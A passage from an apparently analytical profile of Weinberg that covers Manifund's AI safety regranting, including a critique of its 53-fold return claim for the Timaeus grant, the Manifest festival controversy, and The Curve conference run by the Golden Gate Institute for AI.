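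Another commenter, Elizabeth, was not fully satisfied by Chen's answer but thought that only the anonymous donor had standing to object. Weinberg said they had told their main donor in advance. This is a weaker defense than it seems, because D's money paid for the large budgets, while Weinberg's budget came mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's general support. Chen reasonably pointed out that staff at other EA funders also choose grants, but his case differed because he had helped give a budget to his spouse, at an organization where he was one of three board members.

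Another complaint was that the regrantors came from too narrow a circle. Weinberg largely agreed, and was disappointed that the group included so few people even from the UK, the other main center of EA. She attributed this to the team living in San Francisco and asked for suggestions. The narrow circle mattered because regrantors were supposed to find people other funders would miss.

### Weinberg's grants

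Weinberg justified the Freedman grant partly by estimating that $13,000 would make Freedman about 5% more productive for a year. She thought Freedman's work was easily worth a six-figure salary and probably a seven-figure one. With a 5% gain, the grant breaks even if a year of Freedman's work is worth $260,000. It returns almost four times its cost if that year is worth $1 million, and loses money if it is worth $100,000. The 5% was a guess, so the calculation mainly shows how valuable Weinberg thought AI safety researchers were.

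She did not claim she could judge the research itself. She relied on outside signs of quality, such as Freedman's PhD program, her co-authors and her advising sessions, which had gone well enough for the careers charity 80,000 Hours to fund them. Hubinger, who knew the field much better, also had no strong view on how good the research was, but agreed that funding her to continue was worthwhile. Weinberg raised the fundraising target twice, from $34,000 to $58,000, to cover taxes and everything else Freedman thought she could use. The page raised about $23,000.

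The second grant went to the Donations List Website, Vipul Naik's database, which had supplied most of OpenBook's data. Weinberg therefore knew its value from experience, which is the kind of knowledge regranting is supposed to use, but she was also rewarding a project that had helped her own.

In Manifund's review of the year, Weinberg signed a short case for MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS had raised $190,000 on the site from six donors and two regrantors. She argued that if AI safety is short of talent more than money, a program like MATS turns money into the talent the field needs. As evidence that it works, she noted that many of its alumni had joined safety teams at leading AI companies, and that the two regrantors, Hubinger and Tristan Hume, both worked at Anthropic and were willing to pay for the talent MATS supplied.

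The condition in her argument was doubtful by then, since she and Chen wrote elsewhere in the same review that EA was more constrained by funding than it had been. Hubinger and Hume were also spending a donor's money, not their own or Anthropic's, so their grants are weaker evidence of what the company would pay. Manifund (2025) used Hubinger's MATS grant as an example of a less exciting choice, because large funders already knew MATS well. Manifund would have preferred that he fund the researchers he mentored there.

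Hubinger had done that with the grant that became Manifund's best-known success. In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for six months of work on developmental interpretability, which aims to understand a neural network by studying how its internal structure forms during training, especially at points where it changes abruptly. They had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed but had no other funding yet. The group soon became an organization called Timaeus.

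Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and gave $100,000. Weinberg and Ryan Kidd of MATS then added money because of his funding and endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?*, and Marcus Abramovitch also contributed. The total came to $143,200, so the other three gave about $43,000 between them. Weinberg recognized a good opportunity and helped fund it, but the grant relied mostly on Hubinger's judgment.

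Their public comments may have been useful too. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that the public support had helped Timaeus win later grants. Manifund's accounts differ on whose comments mattered. In 2025 it credited Hubinger and Kidd, and in the later post it credited Hubinger, Abramovitch and Weinberg.

### Did the Timaeus grant return 53 times its cost?

In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund asked what the 2023 grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup.

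About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of the new grant, or $32 million. That is about 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. Multiplying the regrantors' $143,200 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

The calculation treats each year's donations as a funding round and assumes that donors always buy the same share of the organization. On that assumption, a 53-fold increase in donations means the organization became 53 times as valuable. But Manifund left out dilution, which reduces earlier investors' stakes when a startup sells new shares. If donors had bought 20% of Timaeus in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept only about half of their stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Manifund's part would then be worth about $3.9 million, which is less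 than the regranting total. The claim that this one grant paid for the whole program holds only if each later round sold less than about 12%.

A larger problem is that fundraising is a poor measure of value. Coefficient Giving's $160 million pays for work that Resolution has not done yet. It shows that a major funder has high hopes for the organization, but nobody has offered to pay that much for the results of the 2023 project. Judges in the certificate rounds at least had to decide what a finished project was worth.

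The estimate also doesn't show what would have happened without the regrantors. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have raised its later money anyway, and Timaeus had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave it $455,000 that fall. The clearer benefit is that the team could start months earlier, as Hoogland confirmed. The estimate doesn't measure that benefit, because it gives every 2023 donor the same return, whether they donated in August or November.

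Manifund also chose this grant after learning how it had turned out. Comparing the return with all regranting spending partly corrects for this, since it counts every other grant as worth nothing. Venture investors judge their portfolios in a similar way, and a few successes often pay for many failures. But Manifund adopted the method after the merger had made this grant look very successful. It would be a fairer test of the regrantors' judgment to apply the method to every 2023 grant, including those whose recipients never raised money again.

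Manifund also had a reason to prefer a high estimate. It repeated the $7.6 million figure in an appeal for new regranting money, which asked donors to contribute an extra 5% toward Manifund's running costs (Manifund, 2026). The grant was probably very good, because it was early, fairly cheap and based on knowledge that few other funders had, but the estimate adds little to that case.

### Regranting since 2023

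Manifund has run the program every year since. When it announced the first ten regrantors for 2025, each with at least $100,000, it had raised $2.25 million. Neither Chen nor Weinberg was among them. Under the new criteria, a regrantor should have time to look for projects, ideally at least five hours a month, which suggests that the team had learned from D's overcommitted experts. Thirteen regrantors eventually gave away about $2 million.

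Regrantors did not always make the small, early grants that Manifund wanted. Manifund had described the program as a way to start new projects with $5,000 to $50,000 each. The largest recipient of 2025 was Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. According to Manifund's public dashboard, it got $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

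For 2026, Manifund asked for at least $2 million, enough to repeat the previous year's program, and set a target of $5 million. The larger program would give $200,000 each to 15 regrantors with good records and $50,000 each to 20 others, a total of $4 million before any increases for those who did well. Manifund also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to become self-funded regrantors. It hoped that employees of AI companies, who now had more money to give, would fund part of their own budgets.

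By late November 2026, Manifund's home page showed $5.64 million given through regrantors since the program began. If that total is comparable with the $5.2 million in the appeal, only about $440,000 had gone out since the appeal, so most of the hoped-for expansion had not yet reached grantees.

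## After 2023: Manifest, The Curve and the Golden Gate Institute for AI

In the spring of 2024, as Manifund became less enthusiastic about impact certificates, Weinberg's work there shifted from software toward events. The first was Manifest, a festival for people interested in forecasting and prediction markets. Manifund described it as more of a Manifold event in spirit, but Manifund's team planned it, with Weinberg and Saul Munn as co-leads. Munn had just become Manifund's first new full-time employee, in charge of strategy and operations.

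### Manifest 2024

The first Manifest, in September 2023, drew 250 people. Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10* lists the choice of Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus full of small spaces for conversation, first among the reasons it worked. It lists the choice of organizers second, including Munn, whom Manifold took a chance on after two video calls.

The organizers hoped 500 to 700 people would attend the second festival, on June 7–9, 2024, according to Manifold's *Come to Manifest 2024*. They also added a week of coworking and evening events beforehand. Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2024* (2024) lists Weinberg, Munn and Chen as the team, and still lists Weinberg as co-founder and software engineer at Manifund.

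Attendees who filled out the feedback form gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the festival. But an article in The Guardian and an anonymous review on the EA Forum criticized the organizers for inviting a handful of speakers whom the writers called racist.

Chen replied that he had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, and that people should direct any anger at him, not at Weinberg or Munn. He argued that most of the guests were uncontroversial and that he didn't endorse everything the others had written. Prediction markets need people who disagree, and he hoped that meeting in person would make them less hostile. He also disclosed that the three organizers had worried a couple of months earlier about having too many controversial guests, and that he had responded by inviting more people known for being warm and kind.

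Weinberg conceded more. She thought she could defend each invitation separately, but said the number of provocative guests was "weirdly high" and apologized to the reviewer for how that had affected the weekend. She suspected a spiral in which a few provocative early guests attract others like them and put off people who dislike that style. The team had given some guests free tickets without listing them on the website. Weinberg had considered leaving off more of the controversial ones, but that seemed dishonest. She opposed banning people or ideas, but wanted a different balance at any future festival.

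Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank, wrote that he stayed away from the festival because of some of the guests, and that the organizers underestimated what they lost as a result. Weinberg told him the organizers would value having him there, but objected to his suggestion that they found offensive opinions fun. She wrote that the fun was the dancing, karaoke and s'mores. A Black attendee who had almost stayed home because of one speaker enjoyed the weekend overall, but thought many people would not have.

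Weinberg's account of the problem is more convincing than Chen's, because the critics objected to the overall mix of guests, and defending each guest individually doesn't answer that. The 9.0 average doesn't answer it either, since people like Wildeford never saw the form. Manifold and Manifund hosted Manifest again in June 2025 (*Manifest 2025*).

### The first Curve

Weinberg had defended inviting one controversial guest because he came to debate Holly Elmore, who runs the advocacy group PauseAI US, on whether to speed up AI development or pause it. She thought his work on AI was doing a lot of harm, but a friend in AI safety told her he had learned a lot from the debate. The Curve, the conference she founded later that year, was built around meetings of this kind.

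The Curve took place at Lighthaven on November 22–24, 2024. *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, its page for potential sponsors, described an event for 150 people, nearly all of them invited. They would include staff of leading AI companies, safety researchers, journalists and investors, and both supporters of faster progress and people who wanted to slow it down. The standard sponsorship cost $10,000, and Weinberg was the contact. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 352* advertised the event as the work of "the Manifold/Manifest/Manifund team".

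Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who co-founded the startup that became Google Docs, gives the clearest statement of Weinberg's role. In *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Second Thoughts, he wrote that she had "founded and ran The Curve". He also called the event a "smash success". Newman was about to start an organization with Weinberg, so his praise should be given somewhat less weight, but he had little reason to get her role wrong.

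### The Golden Gate Institute for AI

Newman, Weinberg and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit think tank in San Francisco, in the spring of 2025. Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who had run a venture fund for social causes and an AI consulting practice for nonprofits, became chief executive, and Newman became chairman and president.

Newman argued that the institute was needed because even specialists could not make sense of expert disagreement about AI. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, projected superintelligence in as little as three years. At about the same time, two researchers from Epoch AI gave an interview titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away" (AGI means AI with human-level general ability). Newman, who had worked in technology for 40 years and followed the subject daily, could not work out how the two views related. He thought the first Curve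 had shown that putting such people in a room together helped, and that few others were doing it.

The institute's two main activities are bringing people together and publishing analysis for a general audience, mostly in Newman's newsletter. It covers the speed of AI progress, AI's effects on the economy, democracy and government, and how to obtain AI's benefits. The two activities are meant to inform each other. For example, after one early discussion, the group published a post on the human activities that AI still did badly.

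The Packard Foundation gave the institute $450,000 in core support. This is money for running an organization, which Manifund had found hard to raise.

### How the conference works

The institute made The Curve an annual event and gradually took over from Manifund as host.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 22–24 | October 3–5 | October 2–4 |
| Attendance | 220 | about 350 | a few hundred |
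| Host | Manifold and Manifund's team | The institute and Manifund | The institute |
| Weinberg's documented role | Founded and ran it; handled sponsorship | Co-founder of the institute | None given |

People apply or are recommended, and the organizers choose whom to invite, looking for a mix of opinions, professions and kinds of influence. Past participants include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of its dangers; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods; Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers; and Joe Allen, who opposes human-machine merging in his writing for Steve Bannon's show War Room. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the page for the 2026 conference, also lists members of Congress, more union leaders and the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wildeford, who had stayed away from Manifest, is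 among the speakers too.

The organizers encourage attendees to skip sessions to talk to each other. They provide a roster to help people find each other, and the venue stays open late. The program is mostly workshops, debates and interviews, and speakers often hold office hours afterwards. Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This allows employees of AI companies, for instance, to depart from their employers' public positions.

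Individual tickets for 2026 cost $450 to $1,200 depending on when people bought them, and the organizers offered discounts to anyone who couldn't pay. Sponsors could buy sessions, which is odd for a conference whose main attraction is careful selection. A sponsorship page for an edition of about 250 people listed packages from $8,000 to $80,000. Every package from $20,000 up included a session, and the most expensive included a prime-time slot on the main stage.

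Eli Pariser, an author who attended in 2025, described the debates in *What I Saw Around The Curve*. In one session, *AI 2027*'s lead author met Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly through existing institutions. They agreed that AI's coding ability and revenue would grow quickly over the next year, and that progress in a laboratory is very different from use in the wider world. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Kapoor's side thought this was far off, if it happened at all. The most crowded session was Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interview with Allen.

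### What attendees say it achieved

Most of the published praise for the conference appears in material from its organizers. The institute's founding announcement, Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025) and the page for 2026 all quote the journalist Kevin Roose's remark that the conference felt like an event "where history was happening". Roose was also a listed speaker for 2026. For Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, the organizers asked a few of the 350 people at the 2025 conference for their thoughts and bolded the parts they liked.

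Some of these reflections are fairly specific. Weingarten heard dozens of ideas about student privacy and AI safety that she hoped to use in training for union members. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right had similar fears about AI and might form a coalition. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology found unexpected agreement on privacy between left and right, but asked whether it could lead to shared action. Everyone wrote soon after the conference, so the reflections are good evidence that people met and exchanged ideas, but very little evidence of what they did next.

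Attendees who published their own accounts were also mostly positive. In *Bending the Curve* (2025), Mowshowitz described people who wanted to accelerate AI and people who feared it mostly getting along. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was more critical in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*. He called the event worthwhile but was struck that nobody was discussing how AI models work, and that everyone seemed convinced human-level AI was coming soon. In many debates, participants took the sequence of events in *AI 2027* for granted and argued only about the dates. Lambert, who expected slower progress, thought this was risky. He was also surprised by how little attention China's freely available models received.

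The admission criteria probably explain part of what Lambert saw. The organizers want people with opposing views, but they also want people who expect AI to transform society. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype is less likely to get in, so agreement at The Curve that AI will soon be very powerful is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. Agreement on what to do about it is more informative, because the organizers invite people who disagree about that.

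### A limit on intelligence

Casey Newton reported agreement of that second kind in the technology newsletter Platformer. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026), he wrote that several speakers at The Curve had said society may want to limit how intelligent future AI systems can become. A strict enough limit would amount to a ban on superhuman AI. Newton called this the most striking idea he heard all weekend.

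The speakers gave few details, so Newton suggested some forms the limit might take. Governments or companies could restrict the use of the best models for AI research, cap the computing power a system can use or the number of copies it can run, or block the release of models above a certain level of ability. He pointed out that nobody yet has the means to enforce such rules, that no company or country could impose them alone, and that the US government opposed them. It is also unclear how to define or measure the intelligence to be capped.

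Newton heard the comments under the Chatham House Rule, so he could not name the speakers. Readers can't tell how many there were or whether they worked for AI companies. This matters because a proposal to cap AI means something different coming from a company executive than from a longtime campaigner. Newton was also listed as a speaker at the conference, and he disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, whose chief executive had publicly called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Newton's report is good evidence that people at the conference discussed the idea seriously, but weak evidence of how much support it has.

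*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a similar mood. In 2025, Pariser had found that people generally thought recursive self-improvement was at least a few years away. A year later, most people he spoke with thought it would begin within three to six months unless something changed, and he described the fear as close to panic. A friend at a major AI company told him that the companies had plans for controlling their systems for the next 14 months but no reasonable plans after that. The institute published both of Pariser's accounts, and he warned that he saw only a small part of the event.

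### Leaving Manifund

The public record does not show when Weinberg stopped working full-time at Manifund. The Manifest page still listed her as Manifund's software engineer in June 2024, and by the spring of 2025 Newman was introducing her as a co-founder of the institute. She probably left her full-time job between those dates, though she may have kept some connection for longer, since Manifund co-hosted The Curve in October 2025.

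Weinberg became Director of Events at the institute, according to the "about" page of Newman's newsletter, which still listed her under that title in April 2026. She therefore probably worked on the 2025 conference, but the published pages don't show how the organizers divided the work. For 2026, the conference page lists someone named Meghan, the Director of The Curve, as the contact for sponsors and does not mention Weinberg.

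Weinberg's most recent known job is senior program manager at Constellation. Her start date there is not public, and there is no public information on whether she still does any work for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. The institute names her on its founding team, but that list could include people who have since left.
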